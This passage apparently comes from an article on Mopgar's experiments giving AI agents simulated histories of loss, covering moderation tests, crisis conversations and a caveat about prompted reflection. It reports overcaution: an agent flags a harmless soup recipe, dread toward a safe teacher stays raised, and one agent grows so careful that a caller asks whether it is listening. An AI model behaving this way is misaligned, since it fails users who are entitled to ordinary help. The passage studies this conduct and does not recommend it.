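A second test, on moderating online posts, showed the same pattern. The agent with only numbers flagged a harmless soup recipe in three of five runs, while the other two agents always allowed it. Mopgar also compared the full system with an ordinary model that had read a plain account of four losses, including a death. The full system used ten phrases that connected its caution to its own past, while the ordinary model used none. But the system's prompts include instructions to reflect in this way, so the difference is weak evidence about judgement. The full system's dread ratings were 0.45 points higher for a person in crisis than for someone who was not, compared with 0.40 points for the ordinary model, on a scale of 0 (low), 1 (medium) and 2 (high).

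Some of Mopgar's results suggest that the suffering made agents overcautious. After one person disappeared mid-conversation, an agent's average dread when talking to a teacher who was in no danger rose from 0.25 to 0.75 and stayed there through three further losses. After a suicide, another agent was so careful with its next caller that he asked whether it was listening. An owner who wants an agent to learn from a mistake could start with a plain description of what went wrong.
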